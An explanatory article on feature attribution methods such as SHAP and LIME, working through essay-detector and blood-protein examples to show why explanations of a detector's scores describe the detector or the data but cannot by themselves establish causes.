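# What explanations of a detector's outputs can and cannot show about causes

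## What does an explanation of a detector say, and what do people read into it?

A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score for whether some condition is present. This condition is called the detector's target, written $Y$. Detectors include spam filters and programs that look for hate speech in posts, disease in medical scans or lies in the output of a language model. Most detectors learn from labelled examples, and a person can rarely read what they have learnt, which may be hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights. Researchers and auditors therefore use post hoc explanations, which are descriptions of a detector's behaviour computed after training.

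A typical explanation lists features with a number beside each. The list seldom shows what causes the condition being detected, such as a lie or a disease, though readers easily take it that way. It can mislead them even about what affects the detector's own score.

For a detector that scores essays for machine authorship, the target is whether a language model wrote the essay. A feature, written $X$, is a measurable property of the input that the detector or the analyst uses, such as the essay's length. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors of this kind from 30 features of style and grammar, and the best one correctly labelled about 97% of the test texts in one benchmark. One feature is the number of problems that a grammar checker flags in the text. Human texts had more flagged problems on average in all three collections the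 researchers measured: 14.1 against 6.4 for machine texts in PAN CLEF, 5.3 against 4.5 in COLING, and 5.8 against 4.4 in Ghostbuster.

Suppose a student hands in an essay with two grammar mistakes. The detector flags it, and the explanation reads, "few grammar mistakes raised the score."

### How SHAP arrives at its numbers

A statement like that usually comes from a feature attribution method, which gives each feature a number for its share in a score. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. For feature $i$ the attribution is

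$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the score to expect for someone who knows only the features in $S$:

$$v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S],$$

where $f$ is the detector, $x$ the essay and $z$ a text drawn at random from a reference population. With no features known, $v$ is the detector's average score. With all of them known, it is the essay's actual score. The square bracket holds the change in the expected score on learning feature $i$, and the fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. SHAP thus averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, and the attributions add up to the gap between this essay's score and the average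 score.

A made-up detector with two features shows the arithmetic. Let $x_1$ be the number of grammar mistakes and $x_2$ the number of long words per hundred, let the two be independent across essays, and let

$$f(x)=50-4x_1+2x_2.$$

The average essay has 5 mistakes and 10 long words per hundred, so the average score is 50. The student's essay has 2 mistakes and 9 long words. It scores 60, and the detector flags anything above 55. Someone who knew only about the mistakes would expect $50-8+20=62$, and someone who knew only about the long words would expect $50-20+18=48$. There are two orders, each with weight one half:

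$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(62-50)+\tfrac12(60-48)=12,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(48-50)+\tfrac12(60-62)=-2.$$

The sum checks: $50+12-2=60$. Both orders give the same answer because the detector is linear and the features are independent, and in that case the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i]),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. For the mistakes that is $-4\times(2-5)=12$.

"Few grammar mistakes raised the score" means that this essay scores 12 points higher than it would with the average number of mistakes in the reference population. If the reference essays averaged two mistakes, the same number as this essay, its grammar would get an attribution of zero, even though the essay and its score would be unchanged.

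The sign of an attribution doesn't by itself show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. Here the attribution is positive but the weight is negative, so more mistakes would lower the score. In a linear detector, a reader can work this out by comparing the feature's value with its mean. In a detector built from decision trees, the score can rise and fall several times as a feature increases. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a text detector, in which average sentence lengths under 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to push towards "machine", 20 to 27 towards "human", and 29 to 36 towards "machine" again. A single attribution for sentence length doesn't show these reversals. Summaries across many texts can hide even more, since a common one averages the sizes of the attributions and discards their signs. *Interpretable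 Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) recovers the direction by correlating each feature's value with its signed attribution.

Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with three properties: the attributions sum to the score, absent features get nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when its contribution grows. This uniqueness is much of SHAP's appeal, but all three properties concern $f$. The target $Y$ does not appear in the formula, so SHAP works the same way on a detector trained on random labels. When features correlate, the attributions also depend on how $v$ fills in the missing features. Marginal SHAP fills them in independently of the known features, while conditional SHAP uses the known features to predict them, and the two usually give different numbers.

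### Other kinds of explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simpler model that approximates the detector. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, records the detector's score for each altered version, and uses those scores to assign weights to a short list of words. Versions closest to the original count most. The weights describe how the detector treats that text and close variants of it, and they may be wrong for another text.

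Permutation importance describes a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles the values of one feature, such as mistake count, among the texts and measures how much worse the detector performs.

A saliency map colours each pixel or word of an input by how much a tiny change in it would change the detector's score. The colours usually come from the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel or word.

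Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for analysing a language model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations, for instance to tell true statements from lies. Its success shows that the activations contain the relevant information, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not show whether the model uses it.

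A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as many rarely active features, which people try to label with phrases like "formal tone". Its training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features, so each label is a guess about what the feature means. According to Joshi and colleagues, automatic tests of such labels can give high scores even on random structure.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

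Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to create the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them (*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). A question about the student's essay can illustrate each level.

The association question is how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay, given that the essay has two mistakes. This probability is written $P(Y\mid X=2)$, and we can estimate it from a large enough set of labelled essays.

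An example of a question about intervention is how likely it is that a machine wrote the essay if someone inserts five more mistakes into it. Pearl writes this probability as $P(Y\mid do(X=7))$, where "do" means that somebody set the value rather than found it. Essays found with seven mistakes are more often written by humans, but the probability for this essay is different because inserting mistakes doesn't change who wrote it.

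Suppose a machine did write the text. How many mistakes would the text have contained if the student had written it herself? This is a counterfactual question, and nobody can go back and observe the answer. Answering it requires a model of how this student writes, in addition to whatever experiments show about students in general.

Pearl's central point is that information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. For example, passive observation cannot determine interventional quantities, "regardless of how big the data".

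One reason a feature of a text can correlate with machine authorship is confounding. Suppose a school's collection mixes exam essays with homework. Students wrote all the exam essays, which contain more mistakes because students write them quickly and without a spelling checker. A chatbot wrote some of the homework. In this collection, texts with few mistakes are more likely to be machine-written, even if students at home make as few mistakes as the chatbot. The setting, exam or home, is a confounder, a third factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate.

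One version of the intervention question is easy to answer for a detector. If we insert five mistakes and run the made-up detector again, the score drops from 60 to 40. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, observes that the usual obstacles to causal inference don't apply to a fixed, deterministic model that can be queried, because an analyst can vary each input and observe the counterfactuals directly. These advantages don't extend to the system that the model is about. Watson's example is a patient who receives an unexpected diagnosis of a rare disease from an algorithm. "Why?" can mean "what in the algorithm led to this?" or "what in my body accounts for the disease?", and an explanation that correctly answers the first question may be useless for the second.

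### Three kinds of claim

Three kinds of claim can therefore hide behind one sentence about grammar mistakes.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| About the detector: what changes its score | "Correcting this essay's mistakes raises the detector's score." | Scores for versions of the essay that differ only in their mistakes (input edits) |
| About the data: which features go with the target in the population sampled | "Machine-written essays in this population contain fewer mistakes." | Correct labels and a representative sample; no detector necessary |
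| About causes in the world: what would happen to the target if a feature changed | "Making fewer mistakes makes an essay more likely to be machine-written." | An experiment that changes the feature and observes the target, or observational data plus causal assumptions that someone has defended |

An attribution does not fully establish even the claim about the detector. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that most such methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. These associations are causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

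The claim about the data is based on Pudasaini and colleagues' counts of mistakes per text, and the human texts in their collections are longer. Dividing the average number of mistakes by the average word count still gives a wide gap in PAN CLEF, with about 2.0 mistakes per hundred words for humans and 1.1 for machines. The gap is much smaller in COLING (2.1 against 1.9) and Ghostbuster (0.98 against 0.92), so much of the difference in those two collections may be due to length.

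For some features, readers can easily tell apart claims about the detector, the data and causes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and LIME showed that the word "Posting" was driving a prediction, which is a fact about the detector. The word occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism group, which is a fact about the data. Readers would not conclude from either fact that using the word causes someone to become an atheist.

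An explanation that cites grammar mistakes is easier to misread, because a link between them and machine writing sounds plausible. Detectors tend to present the score as an "AI probability", so "few grammar mistakes raised the score" becomes "few grammar mistakes raised the probability that a machine wrote this". The second version leaves out the detector and the comparison with an average essay. It therefore sounds like a fact about essays in general, and because "raised" is a causal verb, it suggests that clean grammar makes an essay more likely to be a machine's. That can't be right, since proofreading does not change who wrote a text. Yet a teacher relies on something close to it when they hold a flagged essay's clean grammar against the student, as though the detector had uncovered how the essay was produced.

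The reverse causal claim, that machine authorship produces clean grammar, is more sensible. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, built a detector called GECScore on that idea. They found that human texts typically needed 10 to 30 grammatical corrections, while texts from the models of the time needed fewer than 10. They attribute the gap to the limits of human working memory and the models' extensive training. The counts are evidence of a gap in the data, but they do not test this explanation. Part of the gap may come from how the errors were counted, because a language model marked them, and Wu and colleagues argue that such models correct human prose more readily than machine prose.

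An explanation can be faithful to a detector that is wrong. In a sample of 500 texts, the SHAP attributions in NOTAI.AI added up to the detector's output to within 0.00002. But the detector labelled 71 of 1,340 human-written test texts as machine-written, and the attributions for those texts add up equally closely. To guard against misreading, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues allow the language model that puts the attributions into words to report only what influenced the detector, and forbid it to present any of this as proof of who wrote the text. Their interface also lets users subtract an attribution from the output, but warns that the result is not what the detector would have returned without that feature.

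### What readers make of explanations

Experiments with lay readers suggest the warnings are necessary. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. All nine correctly read from a SHAP chart which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt the applicant. Four also thought the chart showed how the score would change if a feature changed, which it does not. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Nine people are too few to establish how common the mistake is, but the interviews show how it happens. When asked for information the chart lacked, participants rarely noticed it was missing and instead answered by guessing how the chart worked.

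People can find an explanation useful without understanding the detector any better. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a user study in which participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods. Yet those who had seen LIME explanations predicted the detector's verdicts about 13% worse than they had before seeing them.

These misreadings concern the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations of a model also change what people believe about causes in the world. Their 93 participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learnt that an AI system had predicted a low salary from nine factors. A third also received counterfactual explanations, which describe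 a change in the input that would flip the prediction. According to one of these, the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

The third group was more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors to try to earn more. It rated them no higher as predictors of salary than the second group did, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes specifically. The effect was small and did not appear for education and job sector, which people already regarded as causes. It appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people, in which a note that the system and its explanations reflect correlations reduced recommendations to the level of the group that saw only predictions.

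A general note of that kind may not prevent subtler mistakes. Xuan and colleagues found that showing people additional, correct explanations often did not correct the original misreading, and people sometimes took the new chart as confirmation of it. In a follow-up study, 316 participants became better at recognising unsupported inferences when a chatbot told them why a chart could not answer their question and then showed them one that could.

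## Why can the same explanation fit several causal structures?

Even a good explanation of an accurate detector may not reveal causes. Post hoc methods compute an explanation from a detector and some data, so if two different causal structures give the same data and the same detector, they also give the same explanation.

### Three worlds with the same data

In a made-up example, $X=1$ means that a person has a high level of a certain blood protein, and $Y=1$ means that the person has a certain disease. Half of all people have a high level, half have the disease, and $X$ and $Y$ agree in 80% of people. Out of 1,000 people, 400 have both, 400 have neither, 100 have only the high protein level and 100 have only the disease.

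A detector trained on these people outputs 0.8 when $X=1$ and 0.2 when $X=0$, which are the true proportions of sick people in the two groups. Its average score is 0.5. A single feature can be added in only one order, so the SHAP value for a person with a high level is $0.8-0.5=+0.3$.

At least three causal structures could lie behind these numbers:

- **World A:** The protein causes the disease. Half of all people have a high level for unrelated reasons, and $Y$ then takes the same value as $X$ with probability 0.8.
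- **World B:** The disease raises the protein level. Half of all people fall ill for unrelated reasons, and $X$ takes the same value as $Y$ with probability 0.8.
- **World C:** A gene variant $Z$, which half of all people carry, affects both. $X$ matches $Z$ with probability 0.9 and $Y$ matches $Z$ with probability 0.875. $X$ and $Y$ agree if both match $Z$ or neither does, which has probability $0.9\times0.875+0.1\times0.125=0.8$.

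Now suppose doctors force $X$ to 1 by injecting everyone with the protein. In World A, 80% of people would have the disease. In World B, the figure would stay at 50% because the protein is only a consequence of the disease. It would also stay at 50% in World C because the injection doesn't change anyone's genes. The detector would give everyone a score of 0.8 in all three worlds, since it responds only to $X$.

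| | World A: $X$ causes $Y$ | World B: $Y$ causes $X$ | World C: $Z$ causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between $X$ and $Y$ | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Detector's score when $X=1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SHAP value for $X=1$ | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $P(X=1\mid do(Y=1))$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The general proof takes only a few lines. Write $E$ for the explanation and $g$ for the method that computes it:

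$$E=g\bigl(f,\,P(X,Y)\bigr).$$

The detector $f$ and the distribution $P(X,Y)$ are the same in all three worlds, so the explanation $E$ is the same too. Suppose some rule $h$ could recover the effect of an intervention from $E$, so that $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))=h(E)$. Then $h$ would have to return 0.8 in World A and 0.5 in World B for the same $E$, which no function can do.

The argument doesn't depend on SHAP. Permutation importance, for example, is also the same in all three worlds, because shuffling $X$ lowers the detector's accuracy from 80% to 50% in each. The training method doesn't matter either, because it receives only the labelled examples, which have the same distribution in all three worlds.

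The data do narrow the range of possible effects. Half of all people already have a high protein level, and if injected protein acts like the natural kind, the injection changes nothing for them. This half consists of the 40% of all people who have a high level and are sick, and the 10% who have a high level and are healthy. The data don't show whether the other half would all be healthy after an injection, all be sick, or something in between, so $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, $P(Y=1\mid do(X=0))$ lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Raising the protein level could therefore change the disease rate by anything from $-20$ to $+80$ percentage points, so the data don't settle whether it would reduce or increase disease.

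*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the sign is reversed. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Of those who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A model that predicted survival from the drug alone would give taking it a SHAP value of about $+0.3$, the same as for the protein.

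Some explanation methods give different answers for different causal structures, but only because the analyst supplies the structure. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) replace the usual value function with the expected score under an intervention, $E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$. They compared four causal models of two correlated features. All four had the same feature distribution, and the predictor used only the second feature. Marginal SHAP gave the same attributions for all four models, and so did ordinary conditional SHAP.

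The causal version of the method can distinguish between two models that have different causal structures. In one model, the first feature is the season and the second is the temperature. The predictor uses the temperature to forecast bike rentals, and the season gets part of the credit because it affects the temperature. In the other, the first feature is the temperature and the second is the season, which the predictor uses to forecast hotel bookings. The temperature gets no credit because changing it would not change the season. The method can make this distinction only if the user specifies which feature affects which.

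### Detection usually runs from effect to cause

Most detectors work in something like World B or World C. A disease produces symptoms, and a writer, human or machine, leaves traces of style in a text. The detector infers the cause from these effects. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call this anticausal prediction and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. Their example is a program that reads handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the program predicts the intended digit from the image. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recounts that he had hoped to make classifiers more robust by building them on causal mechanisms, but then noticed that many classifiers used effects as their inputs.

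Changing an effect usually doesn't change its cause. A drug that lowers a fever doesn't remove the infection that caused it, but it may lower the patient's score from a detector that uses temperature. People can miss this even in familiar settings. In Tešić and Hahn's salary experiments, counterfactual explanations tended to make people more willing to recommend even things that are probably effects of a high salary, such as expensive clothes or a penthouse, as ways to earn more.

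Two hate speech detectors could use identical posts and produce identical explanations even though the text causes the label in one case and the label causes the text in the other. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) sorts language tasks by how researchers collected the data. If people read a text and then label it, the text is a cause of the label. If the label records something that was already true of the author when they wrote, such as their intention, the label is a cause of the text. A detector trained on readers' judgements of posts therefore predicts an effect from its cause, and replacing a slur with a neutral word may well change the judgement. A detector meant to find authors who intend to spread hatred predicts a cause from its effect, and the same replacement would not change the intention.

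Even when the text causes the label, a particular word in it may have no effect on the label. Suppose the name of a football club often appears beside slurs in the training posts. The name will then predict the label "hateful", and may receive a positive attribution, even if readers react only to the slurs.

Medical detectors often use both causes and effects of a disease as features. A detector for lung disease might use smoking, which can cause the disease, and coughing, which the disease can cause. An attribution scores both on the same scale. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) studied an idealised version of this situation, in which the Shapley formula divides up a model's predictive performance and the model always predicts as well as its features allow. They also assumed that every statistical independence in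 the data comes from the causal structure (faithfulness). Under these conditions, the features that improve prediction no matter which others are already in the model are exactly the target's direct causes and direct effects, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

Ma and Tourani also proved that when one feature makes another redundant for predicting the target, the redundant feature gets the lower value. Suppose smoking caused a disease only by damaging the lungs, and a model had accurate measures of both. Lung damage would rank above smoking, although a doctor trying to prevent the disease would address smoking first.

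The causal direction also affects whether a detector's scores stay accurate in a new population. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism linking a cause to its effect stays the same when the cause becomes more or less common. In World A, if only 10% of people had a high protein level, 80% of those people would still have the disease, and the detector's score of 0.8 would still be right. In World B, if only 10% of people had the disease, 80 sick people and 180 healthy people out of every 1,000 would have a high level. Only 31% of people with a high level would be sick, but the detector would still give each of them 0.8.

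### Correlations that come from choosing the sample

A correlation can also arise when neither variable affects the other and no third factor affects both. Makhlouf, Binkyte-Sadauskiene and colleagues illustrate this in *Causality for Fairness and Explainability* with two fair coins. Someone flips both coins 100 times but records the result only when at least one shows heads. In the record, the second coin shows heads every time the first shows tails, but only about half the time when the first shows heads. The coins are independent, so the correlation comes entirely from the recording rule.

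Selection of this kind can reproduce the protein data exactly. Suppose the protein and the disease are unrelated, and each of the four combinations of protein level and disease status occurs in 500 of 2,000 patients. Doctors at one hospital believe that a high protein level indicates the disease, so they regard a case as doubtful when the diagnosis disagrees with the protein test, and they leave three quarters of these cases out of the hospital's archive. The archive then holds all 1,000 patients whose test and diagnosis agree, and 250 of the 1,000 whose test and diagnosis disagree. Test and diagnosis therefore agree in $1000/1250=80\%$ of the records. Half of the records show a high protein level, and half show the disease.

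A detector trained on this archive gives the same scores as before, with the same SHAP value of $+0.3$, but giving people the protein would have no effect on the disease. Here even the claim about the data holds only for the archive. Among all 2,000 patients, a high protein level is not associated with the disease, and the detector would be right only half the time. Collections of essays can have the same problem. If their compilers discard human essays with suspiciously clean grammar because they doubt the labels, they create or strengthen a link between clean grammar and machine authorship.

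### The causal hierarchy theorem

The protein example uses convenient numbers, but the problem is general. Pearl sorts questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every causal system, knowing everything at one level is not enough to answer every question at a higher level.

"Almost every" here means that if we drew a causal system at random from any smooth probability distribution over such systems, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Between association and intervention there are no exceptions. For every causal system, another produces exactly the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention. When the variables depend on one another, we can easily build such a system by letting one hidden factor determine all of them, much as the gene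 does in World C.

The theorem covers systems without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. It guarantees that some causal question remains open, though particular questions may still have answers. It rules out a general method for causal inference that works from the data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, since an analyst can combine data with assumptions about the causal structure.

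An attribution of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect. In one example, treatment and recovery are independent in the data, and the recovery rate is 50% among both treated and untreated patients. A model trained on these data would gain nothing by using treatment to predict recovery. Yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the quarter of patients who would benefit are all untreated in the data.

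Individual cases are also hard to explain because questions such as "did the treatment kill this patient?" are counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which half of all patients survive whether or not they receive a treatment, so a randomised trial finds no average effect in either. The treatment affects nobody in the first world, but in the second it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A patient who died after receiving the treatment would have died anyway in the first world and lived without it in the second. Since the trial results are the same in both worlds, even a perfect trial could not show whether the treatment killed him.

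### What breaks the tie

Real detectors may learn from millions of examples, but that much data would not distinguish the three worlds in the protein example, because the agreement is 80% in all of them. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that percentage more precise, reducing the standard error from 4 percentage points with 100 people to 0.04 with a million.

A better detector doesn't help either, because the one in the example already outputs the true probabilities, and no detector that sees only $X$ could do better. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that suitably designed neural networks can represent any causal system the theorem covers. But a network trained to reproduce the whole system can match the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions, because other networks match the data equally well and give different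 answers. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a topological definition of "almost never".

This limit also applies when the detector is a large language model. Such a model has been trained on texts that describe experiments, and may have learnt that proofreading doesn't change who wrote an essay, but that information comes from other people's causal evidence, not from the labelled essays. A SHAP value for the model still depends only on its scores and the reference texts.

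Measuring more variables sometimes helps distinguish causal structures. If two independent causes share an effect, they are uncorrelated overall but usually become correlated among cases where the effect has the same value, and this pattern can reveal which variables are the causes. Other structures produce the same data even with the extra variables. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ with the reverse, in which $Y$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $X$. If the link between $X$ and $Z$ fails 10% of the time and the link between $Z$ and $Y$ fails 20% of the time, both chains produce the same data. Setting $X$ to 1 gives $P(Y=1)=0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.8=0.74$ in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed one, where $X$ does not affect $Y$.

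With only two variables, there are no such patterns to use, so the analyst needs stronger assumptions. For numerical measurements, Schölkopf and colleagues discuss the assumption that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. Data generated this way fit the assumption in only one direction, except in special cases such as a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise. The method can't find the direction if there is a confounder or if the noise enters in another way.

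Knowledge from outside the dataset is often more useful. Jin and colleagues note that when one variable comes into existence before the other, the earlier one is typically the cause, provided the later one depends on it and the two don't merely share a confounder. For the student's essay, time order rules out World A, because the choice to write it by hand or with a chatbot came before any grammar mistakes. It doesn't decide between World B, where machine authorship produces clean grammar, and World C, where the setting (exam or home) affects both authorship and grammar. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) regard this need for further assumptions as part of what separates causal inference from the study of associations.

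An experiment can provide the missing information. If researchers gave the protein to 50 randomly chosen people, they would expect about 40 cases of the disease in World A and about 25 in each of the other two, a difference that chance would rarely produce. For essays, researchers could distinguish World B from World C by setting the same questions under the same conditions and randomly choosing whether a student or a chatbot answers each one. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to activations inside a language model. Activations in one layer may predict that the model will refuse a request because they help to cause the refusal, or because something in an earlier layer affects both. Changing those activations while leaving the rest of the computation intact can distinguish these two explanations.

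## When does an explanation describe the data and not only the detector?

An explanation may describe the data correctly even if it cannot establish what causes the target. For example, it may show that machine-written essays contain fewer grammar mistakes. A detector learns from labelled examples, so part of what it has learnt reflects the population they came from. The rest reflects chance and how that detector combines its features, and an attribution does not separate this from what reflects the population.

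*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. Auditors want to know about the model itself, for example whether it breaks a law. They are sceptical of it and check it against facts or standards they already have. Scientists who want to learn about the world from a model have to trust it, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that scientists should do so only after several rounds of auditing and improvement.

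Explaining a detector requires different evidence from describing the data. An auditor may give an essay detector a text that nobody would write, such as one with a grammar mistake in every word, because a strange score could reveal a flaw in the detector. A researcher can't use that score to learn how students and chatbots write, because neither would write such a text.

### Why a single weight need not mean anything

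Freiesleben and colleagues follow an imaginary researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. She has real data on students in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She first fits a straight line that predicts a student's maths grade from the grade in Portuguese, $x_p$, whose average is 12.55:

$$\hat y = 10.46+0.77\,(x_p-12.55).$$

Both numbers have a meaning outside the model. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should expect 10.46 in maths, and each additional point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in maths (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). If a straight line fits the students well, Laura can read the association between the two grades directly from the model.

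She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features, and the mean squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. But the network's weights have no such meaning. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for representing each real-world property in a separate part. Dropout, a common technique, discourages this by switching off random parts of the network during training, so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

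Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study will match individual units to concepts, as some researchers hope. Their example is a unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit also often fails to change the prediction in the way its supposed concept would suggest. They think only the whole model, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, represents anything in the world.

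### Property descriptors

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore start from a question about the world and ask whether the best possible model could answer it. A property descriptor is an explanation method that gives the correct answer for that best model and a nearly correct answer for a model close to it. They build one for Laura in five steps.

First, she writes her question as a formula, $E[Y\mid X_p]$, which is the expected maths grade $Y$ of students with a given Portuguese grade $X_p$.

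Second, she checks that the best model contains the answer. What the best model outputs depends on how training penalises errors. If training counts only right and wrong labels, the best model gives the likeliest label, which doesn't show how probable that label is. Laura's network minimises squared error, for which the best model is the expected grade given all features, $m(X)=E[Y\mid X]$. Averaging this over students with the same grade in Portuguese gives her the answer:

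$$E[Y\mid X_p]=E[\,m(X)\mid X_p\,].$$

Third, she replaces $m$ with her own network $\hat m$, which gives the property descriptor $E[\hat m(X)\mid X_p]$. Statisticians call its graph a conditional partial dependence plot, or M-plot.

Fourth, she estimates it by grouping the students by Portuguese grade and averaging the network's predictions in each group. To make the groups larger, she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grades raised or lowered by one to three points. She considers this realistic because students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently.

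Fifth, she estimates how far off the answer may be, since the network differs from the best model and the data are limited. Her confidence intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network. The intervals also rest on the untestable assumption that the training method would arrive at the best model on average over many training sets.

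The same method works for an essay detector whose scores are accurate probabilities. The average score of all texts with two grammar mistakes estimates the share of such texts that a machine wrote. Someone with enough labelled texts could count that share directly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure, and advise against it when a more reliable method is available.

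Even a perfect property descriptor gives only associations, because the best model depends only on how the target varies with the features in the observed population. Laura can learn that students who do well in Portuguese tend to do well in maths, but to learn whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve their maths, she has to add causal assumptions, such as that the other features in the model account for all confounding.

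Watson agrees that an analyst who wants to learn about the system behind the data should use conditional methods, which account for how features occur together. But he writes that these methods are needed to "find the right causal structure", while Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without further assumptions the methods reveal only associations. The protein example supports the reply, since conditional SHAP gives the same value in all three worlds. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Watson also wants the analyst to build a causal model of the system, which would supply the information that conditional methods lack.

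### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Whether a SHAP explanation describes the detector or the data depends on how the method fills in missing features. For example, a detector might use only the first of two features, $f(x)=x_1$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. When both equal 1, the score is 1. The average score is 0, so the two attributions must add up to 1.

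Marginal and conditional SHAP differ here only in the score they expect for someone who knows $x_2$ but not $x_1$. Marginal SHAP ignores the correlation and expects the average, so $v(\{2\})=0$. Conditional SHAP predicts $x_1$ from $x_2$ and expects $v(\{2\})=0.8$. The other values are $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=1$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$ in both versions. Marginal SHAP therefore gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,$$

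and conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4.$$

The marginal values correctly show that the detector ignores $x_2$, and the conditional values that $x_2$ carries information about the score. It would be wrong to infer from the 0.4 that changing $x_2$ would change the score, or from the 0 that $x_2$ is useless for predicting the target.

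Researchers have argued for years over which version is right. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, recounts the dispute. Hugh Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the choice should depend on the purpose: marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". Dominik Janzing and colleagues had defended the marginal version on causal grounds. They separate the quantities in the world from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, a change in one quantity may change others, but an analyst who overwrites one input leaves the other inputs as they were. Averaging marginally therefore gives the expected score after an intervention on the known inputs:

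$$E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. The intervention here is on the detector's inputs, so the result is a causal claim about the detector and not about the target.

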